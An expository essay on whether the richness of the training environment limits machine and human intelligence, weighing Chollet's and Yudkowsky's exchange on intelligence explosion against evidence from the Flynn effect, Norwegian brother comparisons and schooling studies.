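# Is machine capability limited by the richness of the training environment?

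## The claim that environment limits intelligence

Some AI researchers hold that the training environment, rather than the learner, limits how intelligent a person or a machine can become. The training environment is everything a learner learns from, which means upbringing, schooling and culture for a person, and data, tasks, simulators, opponents and feedback for a machine. If these researchers are right, a better learning algorithm gains little without a richer environment. The dispute among AI researchers resembles one that psychologists have had for more than a century about how far the environment shapes mental ability.

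Richness here means the amount of learnable structure in an environment. A thousand copies of one book contain more text than a single copy, but no more structure to learn. A long record of coin flips is varied, but the only thing to learn from it is the odds.

The best-known statement of the claim is in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2017 essay by François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural network library Keras. That December, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the essay and answers it passage by passage.

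### Terms from psychology and machine learning

An IQ is a score on a set of mental tests, scaled so that the population mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The score shows a person's standing relative to others and has no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". Brock (2026) quotes this line in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* and adds that nobody has yet justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts.

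People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the statistical component that the scores share *g*, the general factor. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares it to physical fitness: results in sprinting, swimming and sit-ups would correlate too, and a researcher could extract a fitness factor from them, but even the fittest person would die on the surface of Venus. A factor that is general across human activities can therefore still cover only a narrow range of possible ones.

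Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in one population and its environments, that is associated with genetic differences. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225. If genetic differences were associated with 135 of that (an invented figure), heritability would be 0.6. Heritability describes a population, so it can't be used to divide one person's score into genetic and environmental parts. It is also little evidence of whether the environment matters. If every child got the same schooling, schooling would no longer cause differences in IQ, so heritability would rise, even if the schooling was bad and everybody scored lower.

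Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training a language model. The model reads text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) describes how developers start with random internal settings, have the model assign a probability to each token given the ones before it, and adjust the settings to make the real text more probable. The penalty for each token is its surprisal, −log₂ *p*, so a token the model gave probability 1/2 has a penalty of one bit, and a token it gave 1/8 has a penalty of three. The result is a base model. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to take actions that earn reward.

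IQ does not carry over to machines in any simple way. A person with a very high score probably reasons well in general, but the philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an excellent IQ test score is no reason to assume a machine has broad ability. The human evidence still has a narrower use as a guide to how learners and environments combine.

### Chollet's argument

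Chollet was attacking the idea of an intelligence explosion. As the philosopher David Thorstad states the hypothesis, artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, the improvement accelerates, and the agents quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who built them. In the version Chollet had in mind, a "seed AI" slightly better than humans at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and so on.

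Chollet's first objection is that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, which also includes a body, surroundings, other people and a culture. He thinks believers in an intelligence explosion instead picture a "brain in jar" whose intelligence could be turned up on its own. He argues that all known intelligent systems are specialized, as octopuses are for being octopuses and humans for being human. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no method beats chance across all possible problems. In his example, a newborn human brain put into an octopus at the bottom of the sea might not last more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations of hands that grab and a mouth that sucks.

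Chollet also writes that children who grow up outside human society develop no human intelligence and cannot learn language when they return, though he admits that the evidence is scarce. He concludes that tuning an agent's brain cannot raise its intelligence without limit, just as speeding up one conveyor belt cannot raise a factory's output.

Chollet then asks the reader to imagine a gifted person born 10,000 years ago. That person would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, would never have learned to read or write, and would have met few cognitive challenges. With the same brain, a person born today would get much further. This much is hard to dispute. Chollet adds that he sees no sign that the opportunities in our present environment exceed our cognitive potential, and later states flatly that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck".

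His evidence for that last step is the lives of very intelligent people. If our brains were what limited us, people with extreme IQs would solve problems everyone else thought unsolvable and have extreme control over their circumstances, but mostly they do neither. By the same reasoning, an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would end up about as capable as a smart contemporary. In his account, civilization is what improves over the generations, including its books, mathematics, computers and science. He judges that this improvement has been roughly linear because every advance in one part of civilization runs into the limits of another.

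### Necessity, improvement and a binding cap

"The environment limits intelligence" can mean at least three things, and Chollet's essay slides between them.

*Necessity* is the claim that a learner needs some input. For example, a child who hears no language learns none. *Improvement* is the claim that richer input raises performance, so the same learner does better in a better school or on better data. A *binding cap* is a limit, set by the environment, that learners have already reached, so a better learner would gain nothing until the environment improved.

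Only a binding cap set by the environment would stop an intelligence explosion. If intelligence merely requires an environment, a machine could still need only a week of input before surpassing everyone. If a richer environment merely improves intelligence, a better learner could improve it too. The feral children, if we trust the reports, support the claim that an environment is necessary. The person born 10,000 years ago supports the claim that a richer one helps, as far as a thought experiment can. Chollet's only evidence for a cap is the unremarkable careers of people with high IQs.

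The training environment does set some bound on intelligence, since no learner can extract from a body of text a fact that the text neither contains nor implies. But this is a weak claim, because the bound could be far above anything learners have reached. To show that it limits learners now, someone has to show that they are close to it. Yudkowsky calls skipping this step "bounded, therefore harmless", and points out that a supernova is not infinitely hot either, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from it.

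### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky agrees that problem-solving depends on the environment, and he knows of no major writer on the subject who thinks otherwise. But he argues that human intelligence works across a huge range of surroundings, where human brains outperform those of other primates even in many settings that evolution never prepared them for. People can work on the Moon, for example, because it shares enough deep regularities with the Earth. He would also expect people at a console to learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learned to drive cars and fly planes.

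He answers the argument from feral children by comparing it to vision. The human visual cortex fails to develop properly without light in childhood, but that doesn't make it a blank slate that the visible world fills in. Genes come to depend on whatever the environment reliably supplies, and light was always there, so there was no selection pressure for a visual system that could wire itself up in the dark. Had a tenth of our ancestors' children grown up in total darkness, he thinks we would probably have evolved a way around it, perhaps a retina that feeds the brain simple made-up shapes. Human company was just as reliable as light. The failure of isolated children therefore shows which conditions were reliably present as humans evolved, not how much of human intelligence is stored outside the head. An engineer also need not work within the same limit, since engineers can build things evolution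 never did, such as wheels.

This seems right as a point about inference, but it is less reassuring about the machines that developers actually build. The pretraining that Greene describes starts from random settings, with far less built in than a human infant has, so almost everything must come from the data. The claim that a rich environment is necessary is therefore probably stronger for a language model than for a child. This dependence on data is a design choice, which supports Yudkowsky's view that it could be otherwise, but developers still build models this way.

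He then turns to quantity. It is a mathematical truth that a learner with broad starting assumptions needs *some* experience to master a specific problem. It does not follow that it needs a lot, or that it needs three decades and not three days. He has a worked case for this, Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates how often a coin lands heads. After *M* heads and *N* tails the rule gives heads a probability of

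$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

on the next flip. With no flips seen, that is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6. Suppose the coin really lands heads 73% of the time. A predictor that knew this from the start would do best, but Laplace's rule gets to about three-quarters within the first dozen flips and to about 73% after a couple of hundred. The experience was necessary and it was cheap. How cheap experience is for the problems people care about remains an empirical matter, and a coin with one unknown number is the easiest case there is.

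Yudkowsky answers the argument from high-IQ lives by saying that humans differ very little compared with the range of possible minds. He calls them "the same make and model of car" with small variations. His reason is genetic. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favor the parts. Complex machinery in a sexually reproducing species therefore has to be nearly universal, so Einstein cannot have had whole components that other people lack. Einstein's brain was also not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than anyone else's. Yudkowsky concludes that the range of human ability does not limit what machines can do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show whether humans could reach the Moon. He also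 cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human play at the board game Go after three days of playing itself.

Later events support this reply more than Chollet's argument. Chollet had cited as evidence the fact that brilliant people don't routinely solve major outstanding problems. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) recounts that by September 2026 OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to answer since the 1930s, in 88 hours. Mukunda is skeptical of extrapolating from this result, arguing that learning gets harder the more one knows. Still, the result means that a learner could achieve more with our accumulated mathematics than humans had. We cannot tell from this case whether the models succeeded because they were better learners or because they had a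 larger training environment, since they had read far more than any mathematician could and had also practiced through reinforcement learning.

Responding to the example of the person born 10,000 years ago, Yudkowsky asks in what sense we have used up the opportunities of our own environment. If we had, technology a century from now should be no more advanced than today's. If each opportunity depends on the one before it, a more powerful mind could still move through the sequence faster. And if our brains are not the bottleneck, then speeding up AI researchers a thousandfold, with computers to experiment on but no new physics or biology, should leave the pace of AI research unchanged. Allowing for heavy losses from waiting on experiments, he guesses that progress might go 50 times faster instead of 1,000. The 50 is only a guess, but a strict environmental limit would mean no speed-up at all,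 which is hard to believe.

Chollet could answer that civilization matters more than the individual researcher. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated through an online forum, led by four chess masters. He concludes that people pool their brains inefficiently. A single game is weak evidence, and Kasparov had learned from the same chess culture as his opponents. The computer scientist Boaz (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, takes a position between theirs. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why certain individuals changed history. But he expects that a larger, faster simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery, and he thinks science has been accelerating because its results become tools for further research.

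Yudkowsky shows that nothing in Chollet's essay implies that the environment places a binding cap on intelligence, but he doesn't show that the claim is false. Even AlphaGo Zero, his favorite example, improved against an opponent that got stronger exactly as fast as it did, so a defender of Chollet could count it as a case of an environment growing richer.

### What Chollet has argued since

Chollet repeated the bottleneck claim in a conversation on Lex Fridman's podcast, which gave AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days* its title. He said that very smart people today are not held back by their brains. He compared many of them to Einstein in the patent office, and said Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time. He also said that when one part of a system with many interdependent parts improves, a new bottleneck arises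 elsewhere.

Chollet's word "environment" covers both a shortage of occasions to use intelligence and a shortage of things to learn from. The patent clerk, who already had his upbringing and physics degree, might have faced the first. A world with too few good problems would hide intelligence that had already formed. The training environment sets a limit only in the second case, where the world has too little structure for intelligence to form.

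Chollet's 2019 paper is much more careful. It defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the test differs from the training. Skill is only the output, and with enough data a developer can get any level of skill from a poor learner. His example is a lookup table that finds the nearest stored case and copies the response. Given unlimited examples of play, the table can master any video game, but it will never go beyond those examples.

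The formal version, for a system *IS* that must reach skill *θ* on each task *T*, is

$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

The sum covers the curricula *C* (possible courses of training) that bring the system to the required skill, each weighted by its probability *P_C*. The weight *ω* is the value we place on the task. *GD*, the generalization difficulty, is the share of a good solution that the simplest program with perfect training performance does not supply. *P* is the share of the solution built into the system from the start, and *E* is the relevant new information it received during training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with *GD* of 0.6, both with built-in knowledge of 0.1. The system that needed experience of 0.2 has a ratio of 0.6/0.3 = 2, and the one that needed 0.5 has a ratio of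 0.6/0.6 = 1.

*E* excludes noise and repetition, so it measures richness rather than size. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a course, the ninety steps that follow do not count against the learner.

Chollet's definition of intelligence puts experience in the denominator, which changes what the 2017 claim can mean. Under this definition, a richer environment makes a system more skilled but not more intelligent, because the measure corrects for the added experience. Chollet also separates a system's potential, the best skill it could reach on a task after an ideal curriculum, from the curriculum it actually gets. In these terms, the environment is the limit when a system with greater potential would gain no more skill from the same curriculum. Chollet does not claim in the paper that this is our situation. He writes that we have no *a priori* reason to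 treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound, and that people may build systems that generalize better than we do.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that Chollet's approach to defining intelligence ties it so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that his tests measure a knack for those puzzles. Those tests, the ARC-AGI series, began with the 2019 paper. The third in the series moves from static puzzles to hundreds of unfamiliar interactive environments. Its designers hoped, in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that counting actions would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and machines learn. In the abstract of a talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". This criticism of the learner, or at least of one method of learning, is in tension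 with the older claim that the learner is not the bottleneck.

Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes a post from about April 2026 in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since at some point the ball is round enough that further work makes little visible difference. Towell takes him to mean that humans are already close to that point. Machines would keep their advantages in speed, memory and recall, but people can get most of those from tools.

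This supplies a premise that the 2017 essay lacked. If learners already extract nearly everything they can from their experience, a better learner gains almost nothing, and only more or richer experience can help. The environment would then be a binding limit, but the premise is doubtful. Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables without letting anyone think about them all at once, and that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded where people with every external tool had failed. Chollet's 2019 paper contains similar evidence. People are good at finding short routes through a handful of points on a map, but when experimenters asked for the *longest* route, they did worse than the very simple rule of going to the farthest point each time. People may be close to the best possible learners on the kinds of problems evolution prepared them for, but nobody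 has measured how close they are on other kinds.

### Telling a cap from an improvement

A toy calculation with made-up numbers shows what a binding cap would look like in data. Two learners have quality 2 and 4, and two environments have richness 3 and 5. Skill might be the *minimum* of quality and richness, so that the smaller one decides the result. It might also be their *sum*, so that each helps regardless of the other, or their *product*.

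| Rule | Richness | Skill of learner 2 | Skill of learner 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Minimum | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Product | 3 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Product | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Under the minimum rule, the environment of richness 3 limits the stronger learner to 3, and it would limit a learner of quality 40 to 3 as well. The weaker learner reaches 2 in both environments because its own quality limits it. An environment can therefore limit one learner but not another in the same classroom, which fits Chollet's habit of making the claim about very smart people in particular. Enriching the environment raises the stronger learner to 4, so the gap grows from 1 to 2. Under the sum rule, both learners gain equally and the gap stays at 2.

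A widening gap is therefore one sign of a cap, but not proof of one. Under the product rule, the gap grows from 6 to 10 even though there is no cap and a better learner always does better. Whether the gap widens also depends on the scale. Measured as a ratio, the product rule's gap stays the same, because the stronger learner has exactly twice the skill of the weaker in both environments. With IQ points and exam marks, a one-point difference at the top of the scale may not represent the same difference in skill as one at the bottom.

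The cleaner test is to hold the environment fixed and use a better learner. Under the minimum rule, raising the learner's quality from 4 to 6 at richness 3 does not increase capability, while under the other two rules it always does. Developers can run this experiment on machines, but nobody can run it on people, so the human evidence has to come from cases where the environment changed and the learners stayed roughly the same.

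## Rising and falling IQ scores across generations

People born thirty years apart have almost the same genes on average but grow up in different surroundings. Through most of the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose from one cohort to the next by about three points a decade. Researchers call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it systematically in the 1980s. At that rate, scores rise by fifteen points, or one standard deviation, in fifty years, so an average person from 1950 would have scored about 85 against the norms of 2000.

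Ordinary test results don't show the rise, because publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to detect it. Researchers can give the same people an old version of a test and a new one. If a group averages 106 on the old version and 100 on the new one, the population has probably gained six points in the time between the two versions. Researchers can also give successive cohorts the same unchanged test, as some armies do with conscripts. Both methods can mislead, because a revised test may be harder for reasons unrelated to the population, and the people who take an unchanged test may be selected differently each time.

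The rate of IQ gains varies by country and type of test. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, a paper on the latest Wechsler test for adults, puts the American gain at three points a decade and the fastest national gains at seven or eight. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) gives meta-analytic averages of three points a decade for full-scale IQ, three to four for fluid intelligence and two for crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on earlier knowledge. It is typically measured with a matrices test, in which people find the missing piece of a pattern of figures. Crystallized intelligence is the use of learned knowledge, such as vocabulary.

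Flynn and Dickens (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, note that after 1950 the IQ gains in Britain and the United States were small or absent on the tests closest to reading and arithmetic, but huge on tests of on-the-spot problem-solving, such as making a pattern out of blocks. One would not expect this pattern if children had simply learned more in class.

The rise in scores did not last everywhere. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. A later synthesis found falls in 13 countries in Africa, Europe and the Americas.

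### Why the gains looked impossible

The size of the rise conflicted with what twin studies seemed to show. Identical twins who grow up in separate homes end up with very similar IQs. In 1973 the psychologist Arthur Jensen, working from evidence of this kind, put the genetic share of the variance in IQ at 75 percent, which left a quarter for the environment. A standard deviation is the square root of a variance, so one standard deviation of environmental quality is worth half a standard deviation of IQ:

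$$\sqrt{0.25}\times 15 = 7.5 \text{ IQ points}$$

In 1987 Flynn showed that in one nation after another the current generation outscored the last by about 9 to 20 IQ points, with the Dutch gain at the top of that range. If improving the environment by one standard deviation raises IQ by 7.5 points, a 20-point gain requires the average environment to improve by 20/7.5, or about 2.7, standard deviations in one generation. The average young Dutch person would then have had a better environment than all but about four in a thousand of the previous generation. Flynn and Dickens give a more extreme figure, the top tenth of one percent, or about 3.1 standard deviations. Nobody believed the environment had improved that much, but genes do not change fast enough to explain the gain, so the environment had to be the cause.

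The calculation is unreliable because heritability doesn't reflect changes that affect everyone at once. This doesn't explain why environments seem to have such weak effects within a generation and such strong effects between generations, but the economist Dickens proposed a model that does.

### Small advantages that build on themselves

Flynn and Dickens explain the model with basketball. A child whose genes make her slightly taller and quicker than average is slightly better at the game when she starts school. She enjoys it more, so she plays more, which makes her better still. Then she makes the school team and gets a coach. Her small genetic advantage has become a large advantage in skill, mostly through practice and coaching. Her identical twin in another town probably has a similar history, because the same genes led her into a similar environment, so a twin study's estimate of genetic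 influence would include the effects of practice and coaching.

They think IQ works the same way. A child who is a little better at schoolwork gets encouragement, studies more, goes to the library and is placed in a more advanced class. If that initial advantage is genetic, it lasts for life and keeps having this effect, whereas most environmental luck, such as one good teacher, is temporary.

A stripped-down version of this idea, with invented numbers, shows how much persistence matters. Let *S* be a person's score in points above or below the average, and let it change from year to year by the rule

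$$S_t = G + k\,S_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here *G* is the direct genetic advantage, which never changes, *u* is the year's luck in surroundings, and *k* is the share of last year's score that comes back as a better or worse environment this year. If *k* is 0.8, one point of genetic advantage grows to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points. Luck that changes at random every year partly cancels out, so the feedback multiplies its standard deviation by only 1/√(1 − 0.8²), or about 1.7. Jensen's split of 75 and 25 percent then requires a standard deviation of only 2.6 points for *G* and 4.5 for yearly luck. Genes would be credited with three-quarters of the variance even though their direct effect is smaller than that of a single year's luck.

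Suppose a whole generation's surroundings improve permanently, by enough to add four points to IQ scores directly. That is less than one standard deviation of ordinary luck. Because the improvement lasts, its effect grows fivefold, just as a genetic advantage would, and scores eventually rise by 20 points, about 18 of them within ten years. The necessary change in the environment is therefore 0.9 standard deviations instead of 2.7.

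A temporary improvement in environment raises IQ much less than a lasting one. A four-point boost for one year leaves a gain of only 1.3 points five years later. Flynn and Dickens point to this pattern in enrichment programs for children, which raise IQ a lot at first but lose their effect after the children leave.

Flynn and Dickens add a loop they call the social multiplier. Other people are the most important part of anyone's environment, so a rise in the average causes further rises. In their example, television makes basketball popular, and a few players learn to shoot with either hand. Others imitate them, and soon anyone who wants to excel has to learn to pass with either hand too. Suppose that, in the toy model, a tenth of society's average score also feeds back into everyone's score each year. The multiplier for a society-wide change then rises from 5 to 10, so a two-point improvement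 produces a 20-point gain. Differences between individuals stay the same because everyone gets the same boost.

So high heritability and large environmental gains are compatible, though how plausibly depends on the strength of the feedback. With *k* at 0.5, the same 20 points would need an improvement of about 1.5 standard deviations, which is much harder to believe than 0.9. The model also doesn't identify what started the gains. Flynn and Dickens "very tentatively" suggest schooling, nutrition and disease control up to about 1950, and after that smaller families and more demanding jobs and leisure.

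Critics objected that Dickens and Flynn had no evidence that the match between people's genes and their environments is close or gets closer with age. In Brookings' *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn* (2016), Dickens replies that the growth of heritability with age is such evidence, and that Jensen himself had explained the growth this way. This is a fair answer to Jensen's followers, but growing heritability is one of the facts the 2001 model was built to explain, so it provides only weak independent support for the model.

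If the Dickens-Flynn model is roughly right, it counts against the idea that the environment puts a binding cap on capability. Chollet treats the environment as an external limit on what a good brain can do. In the Dickens-Flynn model, a better learner ends up in a better environment, so the limit rises as the learner improves.

### Norwegian brothers

The model assumes that the environment caused the gains, which not everyone accepted. In 2007 Mingroni, another critic whom Dickens answers, proposed a genetic cause called heterosis, an advantage that children may have when their parents come from genetically dissimilar populations. When scores began to fall, several researchers suspected that less able parents were having more children. Comparing full brothers tests both ideas, because they have the same parents and the younger one therefore has no systematic genetic advantage or disadvantage.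 If scores rise and fall between brothers as much as they do in the population, neither genetic explanation is needed.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, made this comparison with scores from Norway's compulsory military testing. The data covered the vast majority of men born between 1962 and 1991, and administrative records identified their parents and siblings. Among first-born sons, average scores rose from the 1962 cohort to the 1975 cohort and then fell. Differences between brothers followed the same pattern. According to the magazine Reason, scores rose by 0.20 points per birth year within families and 0.18 across them up to the 1975 cohort, then fell by 0.33 points per birth year within families and 0.34 across them. The within-family rates imply that men born in 1975 scored about 2.6 points higher than those born in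 1962, and that men born in 1991 scored about 5.3 points lower than those born in 1975.

The match is very close, but it took some work to get. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explains that a simpler method, which allowed only for birth order and each family's average, also found the rise and the fall. But the fall within families was substantially smaller than the fall across them. The two matched only in a further analysis of families whose first two children were both boys. That analysis allowed for three more things:

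- A boy with a very high score has usually had some luck that his brother won't share, so the brother tends to score closer to the average.
- The gap between older and younger brothers can itself change over time, for instance if more younger brothers finish high school.
- Toward the end of the period more men had no score, and their brothers tended to score low, so the true fall was larger than the raw data suggested.

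These corrections are all reasonable. Even without them, both trends also appear within families, and that alone is hard to explain genetically. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also looked at who was having children and found that more able men were having more.

Their comparison of brothers also excludes environmental causes that differ only between families, since brothers share them. It doesn't identify the remaining cause or show whether the test has become outdated. If a word on the test goes out of use, a younger brother is less likely to know it than an older one. His score is then lower for an environmental reason, even if he reasons just as well.

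### Whether the test still measures the same thing

The condition that rules out this problem is measurement invariance: the test has to measure the same ability in the same way in the cohorts that researchers compare. A standard model treats a person's score on subtest *j* as

$$Y_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j F + e_j$$

*F* is the person's level on the general factor *g*, and the loading *λ* is how strongly the subtest depends on it. The intercept *τ* is the expected score for someone whose *F* is zero, the average in the reference cohort, and *e* is everything else that affects the score. If *τ* and *λ* are the same for every cohort, a change in average scores reflects a change in *F*. But if the vocabulary questions become old-fashioned, that subtest's *τ* drops, and average scores fall even though *F* hasn't changed.

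Researchers can look for this when a test has several subtests. Suppose three subtests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, with scores and *F* both in standard deviations. A rise of half a standard deviation in *F* should raise the scores by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If one score rises by 0.6 and the other two don't change, the change is specific to that subtest.

Checking whether test questions work the same way in different cohorts can reverse a finding. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from France. Researchers reported in 2015 that scores there on the Wechsler test for adults had fallen between 1999 and 2009. A reanalysis attributed the fall to particular questions that worked differently in the two cohorts, and found no evidence of a negative Flynn effect.

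Norway is a good place to apply the check, because its armed forces have used an unchanged test of figure matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning since 1954. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that total scores rose until 1993, around when men born in 1975 reached testing age. Most of the rise came from the matrices, while the later fall came mainly from words and mathematics. In their analysis, neither the rise nor the fall reflects a change in the general factor, and they warn against using the scores to compare cohorts without allowing for changes in how the test works.

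*Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a summary by the IQ-testing company RiotIQ, reports that matrices scores have been steady for the past generation, while mathematics scores are now lower than they were in 1957. According to the summary, Nordmo and colleagues believe that the test's words have become outdated and that Norwegian schools have moved from hand calculation to mathematical concepts.

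Bratsberg and Rogeberg's main conclusion, that the causes are environmental, still holds. Changes in language and in mathematics teaching are environmental, and they affect a younger brother more than an older one, as the comparison of brothers requires. But the result does not show that Norwegians became more intelligent until 1975 and less intelligent afterwards, which is how it is commonly read.

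The finding about *g* is itself weakened by the small number of subtests, since three are few from which to estimate a general factor. When one rises and the other two fall, they share little change that a statistical model could attribute to *g*. A change in a specific ability can still be real, too. A young man who can't do long division on paper lacks a skill his father had, though one who doesn't know an obsolete word is missing very little.

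### Results from Kentucky and Austria

Giangrande and colleagues used data from more than three subtests. They studied 1,187 twins from the Louisville, Kentucky, area who took Wechsler tests for children at up to five ages between 7 and 15. Testing ran from 1957 to 1999 and used three versions of the test, so they could measure the Flynn effect by birth date and by test version in the same children. Full-scale IQ rose by 3.05 points per decade of birth, and scores dropped when a new version with updated norms came in.

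They then tested whether the gains on 11 subtests were proportional to each subtest's loading on *g*. The researchers first assumed that they were, and estimated that *g* rose by 3.1 points a decade. When they dropped the assumption for one subtest at a time, eight of the 11 departed from it. Subtests of fluid ability tended to gain more than their loadings predicted, and verbal ones less. Coding, a timed subtest in which children match symbols to a key, gained 3.25 points a decade more than predicted, and Vocabulary gained 3.25 less.

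Giangrande and colleagues call these departures small to moderate overall, but the largest are as big as the Flynn effect, and Vocabulary showed no significant gain. The model also fitted the data poorly, scoring about 0.62 on an index where researchers usually want more than 0.95. The 3.1-point rise in *g* is therefore much less certain than the rise in IQ scores.

Giangrande and colleagues reject the view, held by some psychologists, that IQ gains are "hollow" when they are not in proportion to *g*. They argue that *g* is a statistical summary and not intelligence itself. They add that iodine deficiency and brain injury also lower scores in patterns that don't follow *g*, yet nobody calls that damage meaningless. Their case that the gains matter is persuasive, but it doesn't settle how general the gains are, and so how far they would carry over to a task that no test includes.

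In Austria, scores kept rising into the 2010s. Andrzejewski and colleagues compared 1,392 residents, aged 14 to 85, from samples that a test publisher collected in 2005, 2011 and 2018. All six subtests showed gains between the first and last samples, from 0.66 standard deviations in verbal comprehension to 0.91 in numerical reasoning. The questions passed a strict test of measurement invariance between the 2011 and 2018 samples, the only two with answers to individual questions.

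The gains are still too large to take at face value. Full-scale scores rose by more than 14 points a decade between 2011 and 2018, and the researchers call some of their own rates implausible. The make-up of the samples is a likely reason. About 32 percent of the people in the 2011 sample had at least qualified for university, against 58 percent in 2018. A population doesn't change that much in seven years, so some of the gain probably reflects who took the test. Measurement invariance doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the questions and not the choice of people.

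Andrzejewski and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the subtests were becoming less correlated, as they would if people were specializing. A single factor accounted for 90.8 percent of the variance in 2005 and 89.2 percent in 2018, a fall that was not statistically significant. In another Austrian study, *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024), Oberleiter and colleagues did find that correlations weakened, by up to 7 percent over as much as 19 years, while scores rose on every subtest.

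They did not find it again in their 2025 study of 204 Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers, whom the armed forces tested between 1992 and 2016. Scores rose on all 12 subtests up to 2007, though several of the rises could be due to chance. Only three subtests covered the whole period, and scores on one of them, verbal analogies, fell by three points a decade. The correlations between subtests showed no systematic change. The study is weak evidence either way, because the group is small and includes only people who passed a demanding selection. Scores on one subtest, verbal arithmetic, rose at a rate of almost 24 points a decade, which reflects changes in who applied or who got through more than changes among Austrians in general.

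### What a plateau would mean

These studies provide strong evidence that the environment greatly affects test scores, but much weaker evidence that it affects general ability. Rising scores support the claim that a richer environment improves performance, at least on the skills tested. They can't show that the environment imposes a binding cap, because scores would rise under any of the minimum, sum and product rules, as long as the environment had been limiting at least some people.

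Oberleiter and colleagues mention the possibility that nutrition, medical care and similar influences have already produced most of the gains they can. Finland and Denmark, which were among the first countries where scores fell, are also among the wealthiest. But this kind of saturation would be the opposite of Chollet's bottleneck, because if a richer environment no longer raises scores, the limit is in the learner, at least for that kind of enrichment. Saturation would also make scores level off, but Norwegian scores dropped by about five points in 16 cohorts.

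A change in what the environment teaches can explain a fall in scores. If schools spend less time on hand calculation, scores on a calculation test will drop even if the schools are as good as before. The Austrian researchers compare this to a decathlete who trains only for the high jump. At first the total score rises. Later the gains in the high jump shrink while the losses in the neglected events add up, so the total stalls and then falls because the athlete has specialized, not because of a general decline in ability. The Dickens-Flynn feedback would enlarge such a change, since it multiplies small lasting losses as well as gains.

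An outdated test can make scores plateau as well as fall. Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson (2024), in *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test*, examined the answers of 113,671 people who took the Norwegian matrices test between 2011 and 2017. They found the test generally imprecise at the upper end of the scale. If the most able young Norwegians had kept improving at matrices, their scores might have barely risen.

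The Norwegian fall is therefore probably due to a mixture of dated words in the test and less practice at arithmetic. The flat matrices scores are harder to interpret, because saturation and a test that has become too easy would both produce them. Giving several successive cohorts the same new, harder matrices test would distinguish the two, because under saturation scores would stay flat even with plenty of room to rise.

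## What an extra year of school does to test scores

Schooling, nutrition, family size and many other influences on test scores change together from one generation to the next. Studies of schooling estimate the effect of one of these alone, in IQ points per extra year of school.

In *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, Brinch and Galloway found a raw difference of about five IQ points for each additional year of education among Norwegian men born in the 1950s. But children who do well on tests tend to stay in school longer, so part of that difference existed before the extra schooling. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, found a correlation of 0.42 between Scottish people's IQ at age 11 and the years of education they went on to complete.

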